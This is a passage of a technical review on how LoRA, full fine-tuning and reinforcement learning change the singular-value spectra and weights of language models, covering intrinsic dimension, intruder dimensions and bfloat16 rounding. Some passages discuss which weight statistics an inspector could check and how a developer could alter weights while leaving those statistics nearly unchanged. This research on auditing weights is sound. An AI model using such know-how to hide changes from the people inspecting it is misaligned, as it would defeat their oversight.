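Adding a single entry of 1.2 makes the largest weight eleven times larger, but the spectral norm does not change because the added direction is below the threshold of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. The reverse edit would remove an extreme weight, also by changing a single entry, although a model may depend on such a weight to work at all.

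Limiting the size of an update does protect these statistics. No entry of Δ can exceed Δ's spectral norm in magnitude, so an update of relative size 0.1% changes no weight of the random matrix by more than 0.082. That is less than the largest weight already in the matrix, and the effect on the kurtosis is negligible.

### Intrinsic dimension and random projections

Fine-tuning can work with very few trained parameters, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it changes the weights very little. The idea of training so few parameters goes back to *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), which examined how many trained parameters a network needs.

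"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" begins with a toy problem in which a list of 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first 100 numbers must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on. From any solution, the list can change in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. The intrinsic dimension is the number of remaining directions, which is 10.

For a real network nobody can count the conditions, so Li and colleagues estimate them by training in random subspaces:

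1. Freeze the D starting weights as one long list θ₀.
2. Generate a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, each column of length 1, and freeze it as well.
3. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero, and train only z.
4. Repeat with larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. That d is the intrinsic dimension, written d₉₀.

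d₉₀ depends heavily on the task and much less on the size of the network. It was about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits. It was about 190,000 for a five-layer network with 959,610 weights when the labels were shuffled, so that the network could only memorise them. Across 20 digit classifiers whose weight counts differed by a factor of 24, d₉₀ differed by a factor of only 1.33.

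Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. Storing P for RoBERTa-Large, a model of about 355 million weights, would have taken 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which multiplies by a matrix that behaves like a random one without storing it. They also tried a variant that spends a few of the d parameters on a separate scale for each layer, and it gave the lowest figures:

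| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC (about 3,700 training examples) | d₉₀ on QQP (about 363,000) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP does the same for two questions. The well-known figure of 200 parameters is for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. The 90% bar is fairly lenient for such yes-or-no tasks. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, a restricted run needs only 76.5% to pass, and guessing gets about half the answers right when the two classes are balanced.

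Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that d₉₀ on six tasks kept falling over 200,000 steps of pretraining. d₉₀ might therefore indicate how long a model was pretrained, but it would be a poor indicator for an inspector because it also falls with model size, varies with the pretraining method, and takes many fine-tuning runs to measure.

Later work suggests that the measured intrinsic dimension depends on more than the model and the task. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that it also depends on the tolerance and on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Training in a random subspace can fail even when the subspace contains a solution. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) varies the size of a LoRA adapter instead of using random projections across all the weights,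 which it reports are hard to optimise in larger models.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) also used an adapter, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning and 13 trained parameters, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gain is hard to judge from that test, because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. The average score on six mathematics tests was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

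Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked answers, did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120. Larger models needed fewer parameters, in line with the 2020 trend, but Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training mostly changes the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The result covers only mathematics.

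### Few parameters, but not low rank

None of this makes the updates low-rank. Each column of P contains a random number for every weight in the network. The part that belongs to one weight matrix, laid out as a matrix again, is a random matrix of full rank. With d = 1, the update to that matrix is

Δ = z · G,

where z is the only trained number and G is a fixed random matrix. With d = 207 it is a sum of 207 such terms, which again has full rank with near certainty. *RandLoRA* (2025) is a fine-tuning method that aims for this combination of few trained parameters and full-rank updates.

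The size of the update has no limit either. The columns of P have length 1, so moving z by some distance moves the weights by about the same distance, and z can be as large as training makes it. For example, suppose W is the idealised power-law matrix and the update is a single trained parameter z times a matrix G with Frobenius norm 1. At z = 0.0936, this is the random update in the last column of the first table, and the spectrum hardly changes. At z = 936, the update is ten times as large as W, and the spectrum looks like that of a random matrix, whatever it was after pretraining.

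Restricting training to a random subspace can even make the update larger. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) calculates that 8,192 weights of a model with 1.28 billion capture on average only 6.4 millionths of the subspace in which fine-tuning works. The same arithmetic applies to a random subspace. In RoBERTa-Large, a random 207-dimensional subspace contains on average 207/355,000,000 of the squared length of any given direction. If fine-tuning has to move the weights a certain distance along one particular direction, an update confined to the subspace must be about √(355,000,000/207), or 1,300, times as long as that distance. Most of that length is in irrelevant directions, where it does little harm but still counts towards ‖Δ‖_F.

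The average calculated in the *Super Weights* paper applies to weights that have no special relation to the task, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that sparse training is bound to be inferior whichever weights one picks. In the small networks tested in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, pruning the smallest weights and training the rest often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than a random subspace needed.

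The adapter of Morris and colleagues has few parameters and low rank at once, but the low rank comes from its design. For each weight matrix it takes the top two singular directions, combines a few fixed random 2 × 2 matrices with trained coefficients, and adds

Δ = U₂Σ₂RV₂ᵀ,

where R is the combined 2 × 2 matrix and U₂, Σ₂ and V₂ hold the top two singular directions and values of W. Groups of matrices share coefficients, which is how the total can fall to 13 or even to 1. This Δ has rank at most 2 and acts only within the top two directions. All the other singular values of W therefore stay exactly as they were, a stronger guarantee than interlacing gives. The two that can change have no upper limit.

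The number of trained parameters limits how many statistics a developer can set independently. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* that a smooth map from d parameters to the weights has at most d local degrees of freedom, so the weights it can reach form a surface of at most d dimensions. The values of any list of smooth statistics computed from those weights are also limited to at most d dimensions. With one parameter t, for example, a developer can multiply W by 1 + t to set its Frobenius norm freely, but that choice also determines its spectral norm.

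This limit helps an inspector more when they check more statistics. A model with a few hundred weight matrices has hundreds of thousands of singular values, and 207 parameters cannot set them all to chosen targets. If the inspector reduces them to ten summary numbers, the parameter count no longer rules out an update that sets all ten, although keeping the model useful uses some of the parameters' freedom. The count also assumes that the map is fixed in advance, and a developer who chooses it after looking at W has additional freedom that d does not include.

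A low d₉₀ shows that a solution exists within a small random subspace. It does not restrict ordinary fine-tuning, which trains every weight and can leave that subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues state that no research had yet shown that standard training stays in such a subspace.

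## Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

In experiments, LoRA changes the top of a matrix's spectrum more than full fine-tuning does, even though only LoRA limits the rank of the update. LoRA adapters often add new directions that are among the strongest in the matrix, which full fine-tuning almost never does.

### Spectra after full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compares full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. For both Python code and mathematics, the researchers ran continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, and instruction tuning on questions and answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics).

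For the continued pretraining on code, they computed the singular values of the original matrix W, the fully fine-tuned matrix and the update Δ between them. They plotted all three spectra for one 4096 × 4096 query matrix in layer 26. The tuned spectrum is very close to the original. In both, about half of the singular vectors account for 90% of the variance (the sum of squared singular values). The spectrum of Δ has a similar shape on a smaller scale.

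By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a square matrix of independent random numbers needs about 51% of its singular values to reach 90% of the variance. The figure of one half therefore barely distinguishes the trained query matrix from an untrained one, and its stability under fine-tuning is weak evidence that finer features of the spectrum also survive. The near-overlap of the full curves is better evidence, though it comes from a single matrix.

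Biderman and colleagues found that the updates from full fine-tuning were far from low-rank. They counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance of Δ. At their earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, this count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it grew during training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. For updates of such high rank, interlacing gives at best a loose limit on the spectrum.

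To show how a high-rank update can barely change the spectrum, they added two 1000 × 1000 matrices of random normal numbers, A + cB, with c = 0.1. All the matrices have high rank, yet the spectra of A and A + cB nearly coincide. The variances of independent numbers add, so the entries of the sum have variance 1.01 instead of 1, and the singular values grow by about 0.5%. Even c = 0.5 would raise them by only 12%. Weyl's inequality is a worst-case bound, so for c = 0.1 it allows each singular value to shift by about a tenth of the largest one.

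This demonstration uses no model weights, and real updates aren't independent noise. Biderman and colleagues analysed only continued pretraining, and they caution that updates from instruction tuning may have lower rank. They also caution that a low-rank solution may exist even where full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

### When a low-rank update is enough

The lowest usable rank depends on how much the model has to learn. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, while LoRA solved 22.4% at rank 256 and 16.2% at rank 16. On the much smaller set of code instructions, rank 256 matched the best result of full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%), but rank 16 was still at 35.8% after four passes through the data.

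LoRA models kept more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned models. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 54.5% with full fine-tuning.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that works on fine-tuning, reports a wider sweep that covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate for each setting. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters had nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

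Thinking Machines explain this as the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier work on synthetic data found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so it could store about 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain about 20 billion bits. This is consistent with the gap on HumanEval, but the comparison is crude because a model needn't memorise its training text to learn from it.

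Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers, seems to need much less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines argue that the usual algorithms extract about one bit from each answer, because the only feedback is a single reward at the end. By that estimate, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. In their runs on mathematics, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning.

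Besides rank, whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on which matrices it adapts and on the batch size. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, even with the same number of parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

If a developer uses a rank-1 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 singular values, at most one of them can cross any given threshold. But an inspector can't infer the rank from the model's performance, because full fine-tuning would have performed equally well. Thinking Machines compared the two methods mainly by loss and reward and reported no spectra of the tuned weights, so their results show which ranks are practical but not how those adapters change a spectrum.

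### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of models before and after both kinds of training. They coined the term intruder dimension, and they count the high-ranking ones in a model as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W and of the tuned matrix.
2. Take the ten singular vectors of the tuned matrix with the largest singular values.
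3. Find each one's highest cosine similarity with any original singular vector (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).
4. Count the vector as an intruder if this highest similarity is below a threshold ε.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

An intruder is spread thinly across many of the original vectors, which together span every possible direction. A vector made of four original ones in equal parts has a similarity of 0.5 with each, so when ε = 0.5, an intruder has to be spread more widely than that. In 4,096 dimensions, the most evenly spread vector possible has a similarity of 1/64 with every original one.

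The models were RoBERTa-base, trained on six classification tasks at ranks from 1 to 64; public versions of LLaMA-7B tuned on general instructions; and the Llama-2-7B checkpoints of Biderman and colleagues. In the fully fine-tuned models, the top ten singular vectors almost never included an intruder, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. The Llama-2-7B models tuned with LoRA had intruders at ranks 16, 64 and 256. RoBERTa had them consistently up to rank 16, but had few or none at rank 64.

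They also disappeared from Llama-2-7B at very high rank. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none, and its similarity curve looked much like that of full fine-tuning.

The original singular vectors ranked below an intruder usually remain recognisable, each pushed one place down the list, as one would expect from interlacing. Shuttleworth and colleagues also followed one weight matrix through training and saw an intruder's singular value grow gradually, moving the intruder towards the top of the list while its direction kept changing.

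The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less clear outside the top ten singular vectors. With ε = 0.5 and a larger share of the singular vectors counted, LoRA models still tended to have more intruders, but the two methods looked very similar for the Llama-2-7B models trained on code. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that moving from ordinary language to code requires larger changes. The spacing of singular values may also matter, because neighbouring values in the bulk are so close that a small update can mix many old directions. These mixtures then count as intruders even though the update has added no strong new direction. The top-ten count is therefore more meaningful.

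### Why LoRA produces them

Part of the explanation follows from the rank limit. If Δ has rank r, its squared Frobenius norm is a sum of at most r squared singular values, and the largest of these is at least the average. So

‖Δ‖₂ ≥ ‖Δ‖_F / √r.

A low-rank update has to concentrate its strength in a few directions, while a full-rank one can spread the same Frobenius norm over thousands. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix:

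| Update | Spectral norm of Δ, as a share of its Frobenius norm | Top-ten intruders in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | at least 25% | yes |
| LoRA, rank 64 | at least 12.5% | yes |
| LoRA, rank 256 | at least 6.3% | yes |
| LoRA, rank 2048 | at least 2.2% | none (mathematics) |
| Full fine-tuning | at least 1.6%; 3.1% if the entries are random | almost none |

At rank 2048 the minimum is below the value for a random full-rank update, so the rank no longer forces any unusual concentration. This may explain why the intruder dimensions vanish at that rank.

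The idealised power-law matrix from the earlier examples has a Frobenius norm of 93.6 and a tenth-largest singular value of 5.1. If an update adds one direction with a strength of about 5, unrelated to the existing ones, that direction ends up among the top ten, even though the update's Frobenius norm is only 5% of the matrix's. A full-rank random update with the same Frobenius norm as this one has a spectral norm of 0.16, so it can't move any singular value by more than 0.16, and it barely rotates the leading directions.

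Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a similar case, in which they add a random direction stronger than the largest singular value of W. An intruder can be weaker than this. Its strength has to pass the spike threshold to stand out from a random bulk, and has to roughly match the tenth singular value to enter the top ten of a trained matrix.

Rank alone doesn't determine the outcome, because a high-rank adapter can still learn an update concentrated in a few directions. LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, B and A, which tends to exaggerate differences between their singular values. If both matrices have singular values 3 and 1 along matching directions, their product has 9 and 1. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed A at a random matrix whose singular values were all 1 and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruder dimensions in RoBERTa fell sharply.

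The scale c in front of BA also affects whether intruders appear. In the main experiments c was 2 at every rank. Some LoRA users instead set c = 8/r, which shrinks the adapter's contribution as the rank grows. With this setting, intruders appeared at every rank, even very large ones, and the updates had a lower entropy-based effective rank. For RoBERTa on one language task, full fine-tuning gave an effective rank above 400. A rank-768 adapter, which can learn an update of any rank in a 768-wide model, stayed above 100 with c = 2 but below 50 with c = 8/r.

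Higher learning rates also produced more intruders, without a matching gain in accuracy by the end of training. High rates are common practice, since Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate at which LoRA training remains stable. Training on more data added intruders at rank 8, up to a point, but made little difference at rank 1. The counts were nearly the same across five random seeds. Four variants of LoRA also had intruders, including PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the top singular vectors of W.

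### Intruders, forgetting and task accuracy

Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, models with more intruder dimensions also tended to forget more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Shuttleworth and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on text like its pretraining data. In the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation was 0.59. Neither set of models showed a statistically significant link between intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. At the highest learning rates, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, so LoRA doesn't always have the advantage that Biderman and colleagues found.

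Longer or more aggressive training could produce this correlation by increasing both quantities. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly, without further training. In every matrix that had an intruder, they multiplied the singular value of the highest-ranking one by a factor below 1. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model. MetaMath and Magicoder are the mathematics and code instruction sets, and MNLI and QQP are sentence-comparison tasks.

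| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, factor 0.7 | Forgetting, factor 0.7 | Accuracy, factor 0.3 | Forgetting, factor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMath | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Magicoder | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
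| Llama-2-7B, Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Moderately shrinking the intruders reduced accuracy only slightly and removed a good part of the forgetting. As a control in RoBERTa, the team instead shrank an original singular vector that was next to the intruder in the list and had a similar singular value. This increased forgetting, and accuracy dropped faster than when they shrank the intruder. Together, these results are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting.

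The claim that accuracy hardly depends on an intruder's size holds less well. Scaling the intruders by 0.3 cost the rank-16 mathematics model 15% of its accuracy. RoBERTa at rank 1 lost 18.7% on MNLI with a factor of 0.1, which isn't surprising, since a rank-1 adapter can store what it learns in only one direction. The task seems to need the intruder's direction, but often at a lower strength than training gave it. An intruder's singular value is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned from fine-tuning.

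Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each adapter added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low ranks. Full fine-tuning on the same sequence left the original singular vectors largely intact.

### Adapters in supervised and reinforcement learning

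The comparisons so far used supervised training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, also used reinforcement learning and tracked how the update itself develops under each kind of training. They used eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), and four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. All adapters had rank 16 with c = 2 and covered every linear matrix in the transformer layers. The reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group's average.

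They calculated the effective rank from the squared singular values σ₁², …, σ₁₆² of Δ. If pᵢ is the share of σᵢ² in their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 16 when all 16 directions are equally strong and 1 when a single direction has all the strength. An update with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1 has an effective rank of 2.1. Using the singular values instead of their squares would give about 10, so effective ranks are comparable only between studies that use the same formula.

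Under GRPO, the effective rank of the update fell during training at every learning rate, so the update became more concentrated. In supervised training it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ it began to rise after about 25 steps. These rates also gave the best accuracy in the models that supervised training improved. We can learn little about usable models from the GRPO runs at the two higher rates. In separate runs from the same paper, the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B after GRPO was 42% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and almost zero at 5 × 10⁻⁴.

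Liu and colleagues also measured how far the directions of the update Δ rotated during training. They computed the overlap between its 16 output directions at two points in training as ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F / 16, where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are those directions. The overlap equals 1 if both sets span the same space and is close to 0 if the spaces are nearly perpendicular. At low learning rates, overlap with the directions at step 5 fell much faster under GRPO than in supervised training, but the gap narrowed at higher rates. Output directions generally rotated more than input directions in these runs, where B started at zero and A at random values. When the team swapped the starting values, the input directions rotated more.

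To find the cause, they moved from supervised training to GRPO in steps. Training on the model's own correct answers instead of reference solutions changed the pattern little. Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward produced both the concentration and the faster rotation. Switching from stored answers to newly sampled ones then added little.

Their explanation is that two effects compete. Fitting the task strengthens directions that already respond strongly, which concentrates the update, while random variation in the gradients spreads strength across the other directions. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the answers to one problem have in common. This weakens the spreading effect more than the concentrating one and removes a shared pull that would otherwise keep successive steps pointing the same way. They prove a version of this for a simplified quadratic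 model with groups of two, trained by plain gradient descent. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, so the theorem supports the explanation but does not cover the actual runs.

Concentration affects how visible an update is once the developer merges it into W. In the idealised matrix, a rank-16 update with a Frobenius norm of 5 can place a direction in the top ten if nearly all its strength is in that direction. If the strength is spread evenly, each of the 16 directions has a strength of 1.25, close to the median singular value, and none comes near the top ten. So for a given size, adapters from reinforcement learning should be more likely to produce intruders. Whether they do in practice is unknown, because Liu and colleagues didn't report the size of the updates relative to W or examine the merged matrices. They also didn't compare the adapters with full fine-tuning or test whether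 they avoid W's leading directions, as updates from full-weight reinforcement learning have been reported to do.

### From the adapter to the merged spectrum

The direct measurements of whole spectra before and after training, by Biderman and colleagues and by Borodin and colleagues, are of full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning mainly through singular vectors. They tracked the singular values of individual intruders and computed the effective rank of updates from singular values, but they didn't measure how the bulk of a merged LoRA matrix's spectrum changes. Liu and colleagues measured both singular values and singular subspaces, but only those of Δ.

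The conclusion that LoRA leaves the bulk nearly fixed therefore comes from the interlacing theorem, not from experiments. At rank 16, the theorem allows so little change in the bulk that an experiment would add little. At rank 256, which Biderman and colleagues recommend where memory allows, the limit is much looser, so a measurement would be useful.

At the top of the spectrum, the effect depends on how strong the intruder is and on which statistic the inspector uses. These are approximate results for the idealised matrix after the addition of one new direction:

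| Strength of the added direction | Relative size of Δ | Spectral norm | Stable rank | α, fitted to the largest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 9.47 | 98 | 2.853 |
| 5 | 5% | 9.47 | 98 | 2.849 |
| 12 | 13% | 12.2 | 60 | 2.847 |

The direction of strength 5 is a top-ten intruder. It is easy to find by comparing the new singular vectors with the original ones, but it barely changes the summary statistics. An intruder raises the spectral norm only if its strength exceeds the largest original singular value. Counting intruders requires the singular vectors of the original matrix W, so the finished weights alone are not enough.

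## Reinforcement-learning checkpoints compared with their starting models

Reinforcement learning without an adapter can change every weight and does not limit the rank of the update. Even so, a large share of the stored weights in released models are exactly the same after this stage as before it, and the singular values hardly move. Much of this sparsity comes from the number format in which developers store the weights, and the spectrum can stay stable even when most weights have changed, so the sparsity does not necessarily explain the stable spectrum.

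### How many weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models with the checkpoints from which their reinforcement learning started. They use "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 10⁻⁵ between the two checkpoints.

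By this count, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten pairs of the main comparison. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, was 86.0%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly all matrices.

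A fixed tolerance can overstate the sparsity, because 10⁻⁵ is a large change for a very small weight. A weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would count as unchanged, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken*. Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix shows how much this matters for some models:

| Model after tuning | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
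|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is the same before and after training. They test this by checking whether the two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one, which is less than the gap between any two neighbouring values in the usual storage format. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, but the share is often lower than in the earlier figures.

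The lowest shares of unchanged weights, 36% and 38%, come from unusually long training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Three other reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model left 46% to 54% of the weights unchanged.

### Why a full-rank update may still be concentrated

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates in four models had average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) likewise reports full-rank updates after both reinforcement learning and supervised training. Interlacing therefore gives no useful limit on these spectra.

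The rank of an update doesn't measure how strong its directions are, because it counts every nonzero singular value equally. Suppose an update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix consists of one direction of strength 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ in each entry. Its rank is almost certainly 4,096, but the strong direction accounts for 99.998% of the squared Frobenius norm. The noise has a spectral norm of 0.00013, so by Weyl's inequality it can't move any singular value by more than that, and for an inspector the update behaves like one of rank 1.

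Rounding can add noise that raises the rank of an update. If a developer merges a rank-one update into W and rounds the result for storage, each weight gets a slightly different error, and the difference between the two stored matrices usually has full rank. An update with a rank above 99% of the maximum may therefore be concentrated in a few directions or spread over thousands. Counting how many directions hold 90% of the squared norm, as Biderman and colleagues did for supervised training, would distinguish the two cases.

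### How storage can hide a small change

Most developers run and release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the power of two, and seven hold the position between that power and the next. This gives only 128 evenly spaced values between 0.5 and 1, another 128 between 1 and 2, and so on, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight.

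Near 0.01, the values that can be stored include 0.00995, 0.01001 and 0.01007. If a weight is at 0.01001 and training adds 0.000003, the result rounds back to 0.01001. The stored value changes only when the total change exceeds half the gap between neighboring values. For a weight w, half the gap is between |w|/512 and |w|/256, depending on where |w| lies between two powers of two.

| Weight | Gap to the next larger value | Smallest change that shows | Steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction |
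|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | about 80 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | about 1,300 |

The step size in the last column is the learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* for GRPO training of five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight typically moves by about the learning rate per step, regardless of its gradient's size. About 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than 256 times the learning rate, so a typical single step is too small to change their stored values.

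About 99% of weights had nonzero gradients at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky call this effect "update absorption".

Updates absorbed by rounding can still take effect later. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the optimiser keeps a more precise float32 copy of the weights, and the model computes with a bfloat16 version of it. Small changes add up in the float32 copy until the rounded value changes. If the developer keeps the weights only in bfloat16, each absorbed update is lost permanently.

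Whether a weight looks unchanged at the end of training therefore depends on how consistently its updates point in the same direction. For example, if a weight of 0.01 receives 1,000 updates of size 10⁻⁶, all with the same sign, it moves by 0.001, or about 16 times the gap between adjacent representable values. If the signs are random, the updates mostly cancel and the weight typically moves by about 0.00003, which is roughly the half gap needed to round to a different value. So a weight can receive an update at every step and still end the run with the same stored value.

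Two experiments confirm that rounding affects how sparse the updates are. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, and the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

### Evidence for a special subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues instead interpret the sparsity as evidence that reinforcement learning acts on a small subnetwork and that the other weights play little part. To test this, they trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained the original model with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and PRIME, a method that generates fresh answers and also rewards intermediate steps.

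The retrained models did at least as well as the fully trained ones, with average scores of 41.9 versus 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 versus 69.8 for PRIME. Between the two versions, 94.0% of weights agreed to within 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all weights agreed to within 10⁻⁴.

Agreement to within 10⁻⁴ is a weak result at the learning rate in these runs, 5 × 10⁻⁷, because a weight would need about 200 typical steps in the same direction to move that far. Many of the starting model's weights might pass the same test. The frozen weights were chosen because their stored values had not changed in the full run, so it isn't surprising that freezing them made little difference. The experiment shows that training the selected weights is sufficient, but not that this particular set is necessary. The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues suggests that many different small sets of parameters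 can be sufficient.

Separate training runs tend to change the same weights, which is evidence that some weights are more likely to change than others. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, whereas chance would give 36.7%. The overlap stayed above chance when they also used different data and a different algorithm.

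But this overlap doesn't require a fixed subnetwork. If half the weights each had a 66% chance of changing and the other half a 7% chance, independently in each run, the overlap would also be about 60%. Weight size could produce some of this difference in chances, since small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily and every run starts from the same weights.

The source of the training data also affects how many weights change. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged in one of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, while DPO on answers from elsewhere left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sparse updates. A model that already assigns a high probability to its training answers probably receives smaller or less consistent gradient updates.

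### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues see the sparsity as a sign of a bias in where training changes the model. They explain this bias with three "gates" that act on each update.

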